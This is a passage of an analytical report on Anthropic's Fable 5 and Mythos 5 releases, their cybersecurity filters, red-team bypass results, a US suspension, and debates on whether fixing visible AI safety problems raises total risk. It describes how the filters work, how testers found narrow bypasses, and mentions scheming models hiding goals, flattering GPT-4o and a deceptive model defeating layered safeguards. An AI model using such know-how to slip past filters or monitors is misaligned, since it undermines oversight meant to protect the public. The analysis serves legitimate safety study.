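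Williams and Freund had never expected Anthropic to pause. Since 2024, a footnote had allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Some people felt misled because the company had let them believe the commitment was firm. Williams and Freund concluded that it was better to be honest about the constraints than to leave in place a promise the company would not keep.

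The best argument from defenders of version 3.0 is that a company that must pause when its model passes a threshold has a reason to find that the model hasn't passed it. This problem affects any conditional prohibition in which the developer does the measuring. Anthropic reduced it by removing the required pause, but an independent examiner could have reduced it too. In April the company clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, but it would have had that freedom without a policy.

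### Mythos Preview and its hacking ability

On April 7, 2026, six weeks after version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public. The model was unusually good at hacking. Through a program called Project Glasswing, which included up to $100 million in credits, Anthropic gave selected organizations access to the model so that they could find and fix flaws in important software.

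The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require Anthropic to hold the model back. Hacking had never been one of the policy's formal risk categories, and version 3.0 had removed all mention of it. Even the stronger Mythos 5 later fell into the lower of two cyber risk tiers in a separate framework that Anthropic uses for legal compliance, because it could not run attacks completely on its own. The decision was therefore voluntary, and it came weeks after Anthropic gave up its commitment to hold models back in other cases. The company said it hoped to offer the same level of ability to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse. This was a new conditional prohibition, but Anthropic did not say what test result would meet the condition.

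Skeptics suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating the danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence and distinguished between two steps an attacker must complete: finding a flaw in software and *exploiting* it, which means building an attack that uses the flaw.

Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of them about exploits, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90 percent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of it. Some skeptics had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about equal to it. Others had relied on benchmarks where both models scored close to the maximum.

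The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Disclosures of serious vulnerabilities at 21 major organizations were 142 percent above the 2025 average in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing had paid for extensive searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked open-source program, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI nevertheless concluded that the danger was not just hype. If everyone had these abilities, organizations would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

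In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also judged the model a step up. AISI later found that Mythos 5, starting from inside a simulated and undefended company network, could take it over in 6 out of 10 attempts. So the original objection to releasing these models had a solid basis, at least for exploits.

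### Fable 5 and its filters

Anthropic released two versions of its next model on June 9. Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity filters lifted, went to the organizations that already had Mythos Preview. Fable 5, the same model with filters, went on general sale. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* pointed out that less than three months before this public release, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

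The two versions differ almost entirely in their filters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a document on the model's abilities and risks, reports a test in which models tried to exploit known flaws in the Firefox browser. Mythos 5 without filters produced a working exploit in 88 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent for Claude Opus 4.8, the best model Anthropic had previously released to the public.

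The cybersecurity filter works in two stages. A small detector reads the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. When something is blocked, on most interfaces Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Other filters cover most questions about biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Another filter blocks work on building rival advanced models. Anthropic justified this one by the risk of speeding up developers with weaker safeguards, but it also protects the company's business.

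Anthropic set the filters to block many harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said the filters were triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions. This figure measures the inconvenience to customers, not how many attacks the filters stop. If a million sessions included 100 real attacks, a filter that interrupted 50,000 sessions could catch all 100 or none.

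The biology filter also mattered for Anthropic's formal policy. In one exercise, teams of a biologist and an AI expert used Mythos 5 to plan how to protect rice from an imagined engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist did better than all three teams that had one. Anthropic concluded that the model had still not passed the company's threshold for new kinds of biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

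Anthropic had revised that threshold on May 26, two weeks before the launch. Under version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could significantly help threat actors, such as expert teams with moderate resources, make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. Under the revised version, a model crossed it only if it could replace the scarce experts such a project would need. Since the *System Card* says Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", it may well have crossed the old threshold. The change probably made little practical difference, because version 3.0 mainly required broader filters for models that crossed the threshold, and Fable 5 had them. But readers told only that the model stayed below the threshold would not learn that Anthropic had changed it.

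### What the testers found

Before the release, Anthropic and several outside groups looked for narrow bypasses of the cybersecurity filters, which get the model to do one forbidden task, and universal bypasses, which unlock most or all forbidden tasks. The *System Card* gives these results.

| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public contest | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | About 100,000 attempts | Two narrow bypasses |
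| Private contest | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No bypass |
| AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single harmful questions, then sometimes several steps of an attack |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar filters | At least ten days | An exploit for one Firefox flaw, and some simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar filters | About 20 hours | No bypass |
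| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5 percent of short tasks completed |

The automated attacker had completed 57 percent of the tasks with Opus 4.8 and its usual filters, so the new filters were a large improvement. No tester found a universal bypass. However, AISI was still working on its attack when Fable 5 went on sale, and thought changes then under way might let the attack complete long tasks. AISI also warned that its testing time had been compressed and that its results did not measure how Fable 5 compared with other models.

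The launch announcement reported that an outside contest had found no universal bypass in over 1,000 hours. It did not mention that the contest used Opus 4.8, with filters similar but not identical to Fable 5's. Anthropic had estimated the hours from the number of attempts, at an average of about 36 seconds each. A private contest tested Fable 5 itself and received 2,000 submissions. If those took as long on average, people spent only about 20 hours attacking that model. The *System Card* discloses which model each contest used and says that contestants could not use highly automated attacks.

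### The limits of red-teaming evidence

Even 1,000 hours of testing on the right model could easily miss a universal bypass. By the rule of three, used earlier for error-free face recognition tests, finding none in 1,000 hours shows with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is at most about three per 1,000 hours. If 100 attackers each spent ten hours on Fable 5 in its first week, for another 1,000 hours in total, the contest result would be compatible with an average of up to about three universal bypasses that week.

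This calculation assumes attackers are about as capable as the contestants. Attackers with more skill or better automation could do more in the same time, but they would risk losing their accounts, a risk the contestants did not face. Once somebody finds and shares a bypass, everyone else can use it until the company notices, whereas a false match affects one person at a time.

Results depend heavily on who does the testing. One outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests, plain and with 30 publicly known bypass techniques, and it complied with none. But AISI's experts got answers to requests of this kind within a few hours. A company that had hired only the first tester could truthfully have reported that its model complied with no harmful requests in testing.

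Which kind of bypass counts as a failure also matters. Anthropic sensibly emphasizes universal bypasses because they would let criminals attack on a large scale. But someone who wants to break into one system may need only a narrow bypass, and testers found some.

Red-teaming cannot prove that no weakness remains, but it can show that attacks have become harder. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best-protected models took longer and more sophisticated attacks to bypass, though vulnerabilities remained. For Fable 5, Anthropic thought it probably could not prevent every bypass, and aimed to make bypasses slow and difficult enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them widely. Whether that works depends on how well the company monitors its users and how fast it responds, which a contest before release does not measure.

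### The government suspends the models

Three days after the launch, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone and put an apology on the launch page.

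The department's letter did not explain the danger. Officials told the company they had learned of a bypass, found by Amazon researchers, for Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding. The company said the bypass was narrow and that requiring a recall in such cases would stop every developer from releasing new models. It supported letting the government block unsafe releases, but under a law with clear and fair procedures.

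Politics may also have played a part. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reports that President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the military use them for all lawful purposes. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, blamed the company's own warnings about its models, writing that if you describe a product as a munition often enough, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

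The suspension lasted 18 days. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new filter, which blocked the reported bypass more than 99 percent of the time but also interrupted more harmless programming work. By Anthropic's account, government testers examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The company also promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. On June 26 the department let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

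If Anthropic's account is right, the new filter is an example of safety work that allowed a deployment while adding very little safety. The company had tested eight other models, including its small and much weaker Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the one exploit in Amazon's report, so blocking Fable 5 from producing it took almost nothing away from attackers. But the filter gave the government the response it wanted to a visible problem. It is unclear how much the filter contributed to the decision compared with the company's promises or the cost of keeping an American product off the market.

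Anthropic then proposed a common scale for the severity of bypasses, drafted with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft rates a bypass by how much it adds to the tools attackers already have, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A bypass that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, regardless of the other criteria. The scale would have given both sides a way to discuss Amazon's report. Under it, the same behavior also becomes less severe as competing models improve, even if the world has become more dangerous.

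### Looser filters in later versions

Anthropic had said from the start that it wanted to narrow the filters. According to its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, it has since changed the biology filter to block far fewer harmless requests, and has released Fable 5.1 and, in November 2026, Fable 5.2. In the company's tests, Fable 5.1 was at least as good at hacking as Mythos 5. According to the Fable 5.1 system card, the model's filters nevertheless allowed some searching for software vulnerabilities.

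Loosening the filters has some justification. People who maintain software need to find its flaws, and Anthropic says it aims to block only exploit development and searches for flaws that other widely available models would miss. Filters can also become more accurate with experience, so that they block less without letting more attacks through. But the filters that justified the June release were stricter than those on the later, more capable model, so the evidence from June does not automatically apply to the later versions.

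### Why Anthropic released Fable 5 when it did

Anthropic said in April that it would release a model of this kind when its safeguards were good enough, and it may simply have kept its word. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem. It accepted filters that annoyed customers, began the unpopular practice of keeping business customers' data for 30 days to detect misuse, published AISI's partial success, and kept Mythos 5 restricted. A company that wanted safeguards only for show would have had little reason to do all this.

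On the other hand, competition may have set the date, and the safeguards may have served as the justification. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that its priority was to release Fable 5 safely "as soon as we could". The *System Card* explains that Anthropic accepted less precise filters "in order to launch Fable more quickly". OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.5, and Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public earlier in June, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Anthropic's policy now treated falling behind competitors as a safety problem, so the company could justify hurrying on grounds of safety as well as profit.

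The strongest evidence that the launch date took priority over the test results is that AISI had not finished testing. Anthropic expected its filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts. AISI had made considerable progress in about two days and was still improving its attack. If test results had decided the date, Anthropic would have had good reason to wait for AISI's. Anthropic could reply that it had always expected some bypasses and had other defenses, but then it is hard to say what result would have delayed the launch.

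The two explanations are compatible. The safeguards probably decided whether Anthropic would sell the model to the public at all, since it had already given up two months of Mythos Preview sales because it lacked them. Competition probably had more influence on how much testing Anthropic considered enough.

Internal records could settle much of this if they showed when Anthropic chose June 9 and what it had agreed would postpone the launch. For future models, the company could publish a pass mark before testing begins. If it delayed a launch because of a bad result, that would also be strong evidence that the tests affect its decisions.

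Incidents since the release are better evidence of whether the safeguards worked than of why Anthropic relied on them. At the end of June, the company said that nobody had found a universal bypass and that the reported bypasses were all minor, but the public had had access to Fable 5 for only three days. A serious attack that relied on Fable 5's special abilities would show that the safeguards had been inadequate. A lack of known attacks would be weaker evidence that they were adequate, because hackers hide their methods and can use other models. It would help to know how many misuse attempts Anthropic's monitoring has caught, how long each had gone on, and how many attempts the company learned about from outsiders.

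Without the filters, Anthropic would probably have kept the model restricted until competitors offered something similar. If Epoch AI's trend continued, ordinary progress would have reached Mythos Preview's level of hacking ability around November 2026 (July 2026 to May 2027 using the ends of its confidence interval). On that estimate, the filters brought the public release forward by about five months. They were meant to keep the hacking ability from the public, so people gained earlier access to the model's other abilities, including software engineering. One early customer said the model had done months of software engineering in days.

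## The argument that solving visible problems can raise total risk

Anthropic's filters dealt with the danger that had kept its best hacking model from the public, and probably brought the release forward by months. That left researchers less time to find dangers that nobody had yet raised as a reason to wait. Seven months earlier, Wei Dai, in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, had argued that safety work can do net harm in this way. Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, posted the argument on LessWrong on November 4, 2025. It has four steps:

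1. Company leaders and policymakers hold back an AI system while it has problems that they can see and understand.
2. Other problems are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders are likely to go ahead even if nobody has solved them.
3. Solving a visible problem removes a reason to wait, which brings deployment forward.
4. Earlier deployment leaves less time to solve the hidden problems.

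Dai calls visible problems "legible" and hidden ones "illegible", and acknowledges that real problems lie on a spectrum between the two. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has "low or even negative expected value" for anyone worried about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. In the extreme case where leaders never deploy a system with an unsolved legible problem, someone would have to solve the problem before deployment anyway, so solving it sooner only brings deployment forward.

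Dai writes that helping leaders see a hidden problem is "almost as good as solving it", because they will then wait for a solution. Dai ranks this above working on hidden problems directly, because researchers are unlikely to both solve an obscure problem and get a company that doesn't see it to adopt the solution.

Dai added in the comments that work on a hidden problem can become harmful if someone makes that problem visible while other problems stay hidden. Dai argued that researchers should then move to something else, even though their careers and institutions push them to continue. One commenter replied that problems usually become visible gradually, and that solving a half-visible problem is a good way to help more people see it.

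Scheming is a difficult case for the corollary. Gathering evidence that models hide their real goals is clearly good under Dai's argument, because strong evidence might persuade leaders to wait. If researchers then found a way to prevent scheming, leaders could resume deployment with every other hidden problem unsolved. But if leaders would have released scheming models anyway, preventing scheming would be enormously valuable.

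### An example with invented numbers

Dai gave no formula, but a simple one shows when the argument works:

expected harm = P(v + h) + (1 − P)s

P is the chance that leaders deploy the system, v is the harm from its visible problems, h is the harm from its hidden problems, and s is the harm from whatever people use instead. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fix cuts v from 10 to 2 and raises P from 30 to 90 percent.

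| | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of deployment (P) | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Visible harm (v) | 10 | 2 |
| Hidden harm (h) | 5 | 5 |
| Expected harm if the alternative is harmless (s = 0) | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| Expected harm if the alternative is harmful (s = 4) | 7.3 | 6.7 |

The fix cuts the harm from a deployment from 15 to 7, but it triples the chance that one happens. Expected harm rises if the alternative is harmless and falls if the alternative does 4 units of harm. With these numbers, the fix does net harm whenever h exceeds s by more than 2 units.

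In Amsterdam, s was the harm done by caseworkers whose own decisions were biased. For a new chatbot, s might be close to zero, or it might be the harm from a competitor's less careful product. The sum should also include the benefits people miss while a system stays off the market. If those benefits are worth 4 units and the alternative is harmless, the result is the same as with s = 4.

The formula also helps explain why the argument appeals to people who think hidden problems could end humanity. If h is 1,000 and s is zero, the fix raises expected harm from 303 to about 902, and the reduction in visible harm hardly matters. People who think h is small will find the argument strange, because by their estimate the fix is nearly always worth having.

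### Whether leaders would wait

Several people in the thread under Dai's post doubted the first step. One called it the "halt assumption" and pointed out that the Pentagon had announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push companies into deploying a system even if someone had clearly shown a 20 percent chance of catastrophic problems. A third compared chatbots to other software that runs on servers, which companies release early because users will find the bugs and updates can fix them.

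If these commenters are right, fixing visible problems is simply good. If the chance of deployment is 90 percent both before and after the fix, and s is zero, expected harm falls from 13.5 to 6.3.

Dai replied that anyone who doubts the first step can replace "legible" problems with problems that are likely to delay a deployment. Asked for examples, Dai suggested "wokeness" for xAI and, for most companies, a model that says it wants to cause human extinction or helps with terrorism on demand. This change fixes the logic, but the argument then applies to much less work, because most safety research is about other problems.

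Dai had thought of the argument after feeling unexpectedly bad about the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic to work on alignment. One commenter argued that without Carlsmith's help, the document describing how Anthropic's models should behave would be worse, and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon. Another suggested that Carlsmith could make hidden problems visible to people inside the company, and Dai agreed.

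Companies have responded to visible problems in different ways. Meta withdrew its Galactica demo and Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, but Microsoft kept its Bing chatbot online. A company's position in the race may affect its choice. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development while competing with an opponent. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The experiment is only suggestive, because participants were playing a game and had no real company to lose. But it fits the view that a leading developer might wait for a fix while those behind it would not.

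*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) discusses the "safety tax", which is what a developer gives up to make a system safe. The higher the tax, the more tempting it is to skip the safety measures. A researcher who lowers this tax might therefore bring deployment forward, or might lead a company that would have deployed anyway to adopt the safety measures.

One commenter said the post had made them slightly less concerned about protecting against chemical, biological and nuclear threats from AI. This conclusion is risky because it depends on the uncertain premise that companies would delay releasing such models without safeguards. If companies would release them anyway, less work on safeguards would leave the public with more dangerous models and no extra time.

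### What the extra time is worth

The last step of the argument is that more time helps. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports this by noting that safety researchers use AI systems in their work, so if development goes twice as fast, they have only half as long with each generation of systems before a more capable one replaces it. Fierce competition also draws people and computing power away from safety research.

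Suppose leaders will eventually deploy a system, and research on its hidden problems reduces the hidden harm, h, by half a unit a year. A fix that brings deployment forward by three years then leaves 1.5 more units of hidden harm. If nobody is working on the hidden problems, waiting the extra three years only delays the system's benefits.

Waiting can increase the total risk if a catastrophe could happen during the wait. Cutting the monthly risk from 2 percent to 1 percent still raises the total from about 18 percent to about 26 percent if the wait grows from ten months to thirty. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) found this effect in a model of rules for slowing AI down. When safety research was a quarter as productive as in the model's main estimate, a ceiling on risk raised the probability of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points under one way of measuring the danger. At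 the same research productivity, a pause that let safety work continue lowered the probability by 20.5 points. The value of a delay therefore depends on how dangerous the waiting period is and what researchers do during it.

Christiano's defense of human-feedback training raises a different objection, that researchers may have to solve visible problems before they can make progress on hidden ones. Dai anticipated this in a footnote. Dai would dispute whether the visible work is a prerequisite, and would also ask Christiano whether there are problems that are even less visible and would be safer and more valuable to work on. That is a fair question about where to start, but it does not answer the objection for a researcher whose hidden problem does depend on a visible one.

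A commenter also thought that researchers can do their most useful work just before AI becomes dangerous, when they can test ideas on systems that show the problem. By then the problem will probably be visible. Dai compared visible and hidden problems assuming they were equally tractable, but that assumption rarely holds if problems get easier as they become visible. Researchers who followed the corollary would then leave a problem just as they became able to solve it.

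### Hidden from whom?

Readers kept asking for examples of hidden problems. Dai at first declined, expecting that most people would not understand a real example or would dismiss it, which would distract from the argument. One commenter replied that visibility might be a good guide to importance, and that the post could send scarce researchers away from urgent problems "towards fruitless navel-gazing". The commenter suspected that people had neglected many of the hidden problems for good reason.

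Dai pointed to a list of open problems in philosophy that bear on AI, and to a philosopher who thought them important but saw little interest in them among AI researchers. The commenter answered that most of the problems could wait until people had built a very capable AI, provided it let people correct it. Dai worries that people might correct the AI badly, because nobody has settled what is morally right.

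Other participants proposed *gradual disempowerment*, in which people slowly lose influence as AI systems take over economic and political roles, without any system attacking anyone. Some readers find this obvious, while others think it stops being a problem once AI systems do what people intend, so whether a problem counts as hidden depends on the reader.

One commenter thought the post's logic was already present in a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who chooses projects by asking what would improve a company's safety plans when it is about to deploy a very powerful system. On this reading, Shlegeris prepares solutions to problems that companies do not yet see but will see by then. Dai expects many philosophical problems to stay hidden until it is too late. The two could agree on the logic and still choose opposite projects, because they disagree about what executives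 will notice.

Dai also applied the argument to people already campaigning to slow AI down. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, warns the public mainly about misaligned AI taking over. Dai thinks this focus is too narrow, because a breakthrough in alignment would remove the public's reason for holding AI back while other problems remained. *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai's follow-up post listing examples, ends with a broader suggestion from an exchange with another forum user, Will Petillo, that decision-makers could learn that there are probably important problems neither they nor their advisers can see, and that it is very risky to decide based only on the visible ones. This avoids having to explain each problem, but it is hard to turn into a rule because no test could show that no hidden problems remained.

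### When a fix makes the hidden problem worse

In the thread, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth said the post was close to his own thinking, but he worried more that people often make progress on visible problems in ways that make hidden ones "actively worse". His main example was human-feedback training. The flattering version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained partly on users' approval, is a mild case of this.

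A fix of this kind raises h in the formula. Suppose that leaders would deploy with 90 percent probability with or without the fix, s is zero, and the fix cuts v from 10 to 2 but raises h from 5 to 14. Expected harm then rises from 13.5 to 14.4. Wentworth's concern is therefore harder to dismiss than Dai's, because it applies even to companies that would never have waited.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that some current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. A technique that gives people fine control over an AI system can help a malicious user as well as a responsible one. The paper does not consider this enough reason to give up on alignment, and calls the size of the effect an empirical question. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives a more familiar example, in which reducing a model's bias makes it more useful for surveillance.

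Leaders may also overestimate how much protection several fixes provide together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* warns that alignment techniques can share ways of failing. If three safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time, all three fail together 0.1 percent of the time if their failures are independent, but 10 percent of the time if they always fail on the same occasions. A model that pretends to share its developers' goals might defeat several techniques at once.

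Wentworth was less comfortable with Dai's own argument. It set off "alarm bells" because he was suspicious of arguments that condemn a plain improvement on the grounds that other people will respond to it badly. He mentioned the standard reply, "good things are good", without fully endorsing it. Dai answered that many safety researchers already reason this way about work that makes AI more capable, which also does harm only if someone deploys the result too early or fails to secure it. Wentworth thought this work was different because it directly builds something dangerous. Dai then asked about theoretical advances that help others build it.

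Dai is right that the two arguments have a similar structure, but that could equally be a reason to doubt the case against capabilities research. The strength of each argument depends on how likely the bad response is and how large it would be, and neither side offered evidence on that.

### The doomed rock climber

Three philosophers had reached a more extreme conclusion the year before. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, subtitled *A Climb to Armageddon?*, describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up when she asks for chalk to help her grip. The chalk will get her higher but will not prevent the fall, so anyone who gives it to her turns a few broken bones into a likely death. Their argument about AI has four premises:

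1. A safety failure will occur, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

The argument concludes that nobody should provide safety measures for AI. Cappelen and colleagues say the reasoning appears sound but the conclusion is highly implausible, and they challenge readers to identify the false premise. They do not extend the argument to safety in general, since sterilizing a surgical instrument does not obviously make it more dangerous later.

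Dai wants more time before deployment because researchers could use it to solve hidden problems. Cappelen and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a safety measure that postpones the first failure does harm, because it gives AI time to become more powerful.

The argument relies heavily on the premise that failure is unavoidable. Suppose that a failure now would do 10 units of harm and a failure later would do 50. If failure is certain, a safety measure that postpones it raises the harm from 10 to 50. But if the measure also cuts the chance of ever failing to below 20 percent, expected harm falls below 10 and the measure is worth having.

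Cappelen and colleagues call the hope of such an improvement "Optimistic Optimism" and give three reasons to doubt it:

- Every safety measure depends on fallible people, rules or devices, which limits how reliable it can be.
- Near-perfect safety needs very fine control, while random use of great power does plenty of damage.
- Even if AI improves safety as fast as it increases danger, danger will sometimes get ahead by chance, and each lapse does more harm as AI grows more powerful.

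These are good reasons to expect some failures, but they do not make a failure on this scale certain. A constant 1 percent annual risk adds up to a 63 percent chance of failure over a century, but if the risk starts at 1 percent and halves every year, the total stays below 2 percent indefinitely. The disagreement is therefore about how fast safety can improve, and the paper gives no measurements of that.

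Another response, which Cappelen and colleagues call holism, is that we should count the total harm from all failures rather than the size of the first. Suppose that a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and that you can only save the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack much larger, but you should obviously save it. Cappelen and colleagues accept this, but reply that with AI nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen regardless. Preventing small disasters might also bring the large one closer through the licensing effect, because investors fund AI that seems safe and the funding speeds up its development.

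Holists can also hope to learn from a serious first failure. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if chalk makes one climb worse, it makes every later climb worse too. That does not follow if the climber changes her behavior after a fall, and they admit that they have no decisive reply to someone who thinks a bad fall would end climbing for good. They also discuss the view that AI's benefits could outweigh even a final catastrophe, which they regard as a highly speculative gamble.

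The last response they consider is to limit the damage when a failure comes. They object that such measures can also change when failures happen. If damage grows with the square of AI's power, a failure at power 5 does 25 units of harm. If failure is equally likely at power 2 or power 8, the average power is still 5, but the average harm is 34 units. They concede that climbing with handles fixed to the rock "could be a great idea", because the handles would prevent some falls and let the climber slow herself during others. Monitoring that catches misuse early and lets a company cut off the attacker is closer to a handle than to chalk.

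### Risk compensation and economic models

Researchers in other fields have studied *risk compensation*, the idea that people take more risks when they feel safer. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a paper on safety measures in groups of AI agents, summarizes some of the best-known claims. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more aggressively, and that this offset at least part of the protection. Other researchers linked compulsory helmets in youth ice hockey to rougher play. Gerald Wilde proposed in 1982 that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behavior to return to it.

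This summary leaves out studies that found little or no effect. In 2003, the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav examined American seat belt laws and found no significant evidence that belted drivers took more risks. Partial compensation would not be enough for Dai's argument either, because a seat belt still saves lives if drivers cancel a third of its benefit. In the invented example, when s is zero, deployment has to become more than twice as likely before the increase cancels the benefit of the fix.

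Driving may be a poor guide to deployment, though. A driver with a seat belt might go a little faster, while ending a ban can take a technology from no users to millions. The increase can also be tiny, as in Virginia, where police hardly used face recognition after the ban ended. Researchers cannot predict the size of the increase from evidence about drivers.

In a 2026 economic model of AI development by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes the model as showing that low risk sustains perpetual racing and high risk rules it out. A safety improvement that lowered the shared risk far enough could therefore turn restraint into a race. The firms in this model respond to the actual danger, whereas Dai worries about leaders who respond only to the danger they can see.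 Those leaders could abandon restraint while most of the danger remained.

Rules meant to improve safety can also backfire. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that creates a general-purpose AI system and a specialist firm that adapts it for a particular use. A weak safety standard that applies only to the specialist can leave the final product less safe than no standard at all. The creator may, for example, do less safety work because it knows the specialist will have to make up the difference. In the model, suitable standards for both companies improved both safety and performance.

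*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that invests in safety because business customers will then pay more for access. Audits and fines increase safety investment but reduce the profits from using AI, so they might slow its adoption. Subsidies increase both safety investment and profits, at public expense. In the formula, both policies reduce v, but fines tend to lower P while subsidies tend to raise it. If hidden harm is large, fining companies for unsafe models could therefore be a better policy than paying them for safe ones.

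## How researchers can judge the effect of their own work

Researchers can't put exact numbers into models like these before starting a project, but they can usually estimate a range for each quantity and see which one changes the answer. Suppose an AI company has finished but not released a model that is good at hacking, and asks one of its researchers to build a filter that blocks requests for help with attacks. She wants to know whether the filter would reduce total harm or mainly help the company launch a dangerous product. She can work through six questions, starting with the company's plans, because the filter has no licensing effect if the company would release the model anyway.

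### Would the company release the model anyway?

The company's past launches are the best evidence of whether it would postpone a launch because a safeguard was missing or go ahead without it. Signed contracts with delivery dates, or a competitor's recent release, suggest that it won't wait long. Written launch rules are weaker evidence, because a company can rewrite them, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

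A safety filter's presence on a launch checklist does not prove that the company would delay the release without it. Managers may have listed the filter because they expected to have it in time, and they might cross it off if it were late. Researchers can also confuse the effect of a filter with the effect of their own decision to build it. If a researcher refuses and a colleague finishes a similar filter two months later than she would have, her refusal delays the release by two months at most, however long the company would have waited for a filter.

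In the example, the company once delayed a model for a month because it lacked a safeguard, and once launched without one. The researcher's best guess is that the company would have a 60 percent chance of releasing this model without a filter, though she thinks the chance could be anywhere from 20 to 90 percent. With a filter, she puts it at 90 percent.

### Would a perfect filter satisfy the critics?

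Research can answer objections to how well a system performs, but not objections to its purpose. To find out which kind of objection critics have, a researcher can ask critics whether they would accept a system that never made a mistake.

In *A shrinking path to safety*, an Edinburgh Futures Institute essay about Britain's preparations for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger agree that governments need technical expertise. But they ask which technical experts can judge what makes a harm "significant", or whose values an AI system should follow. They argue that even perfect technical measurements would not answer these questions.

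AI safety researchers may rarely hear such objections from their colleagues. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analyzed 6,442 conference papers and found that 83 percent of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics, the field that more often questions a system's purpose. The split may be less sharp than that figure suggests, because the study sorted papers by keyword, and about half of the researchers with at least two papers had used terms from both fields.

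A common mistake is to treat an objection to a system's purpose as a measurable problem with the system. When welfare recipients asked Amsterdam to end its fraud model, for example, the developers removed some variables instead.

Most critics of the model in the example fear that criminals will use it, and a good filter could reassure them. A smaller group objects to the company's plan to sell an unfiltered version to intelligence agencies. A filter can't address that objection, so the researcher counts any harm from those sales among the harms her work doesn't reduce. She estimates the harms her work doesn't reduce at 1 to 10 units, with a best guess of 4, on a scale where misuse of the unfiltered public model would do 10 units of harm.

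### What does the test leave unmeasured?

The researcher might test the filter on 1,000 harmful requests from public lists. Even if it blocks 900 of them, it will probably do worse than that against people who invent new requests or split an attack into harmless-looking steps. Before trusting the score, she can list every way she thinks the model could help an attacker and mark the ones her test covers. She expects the filter to prevent 50 to 90 percent of the misuse harm, with a best guess of 70 percent.

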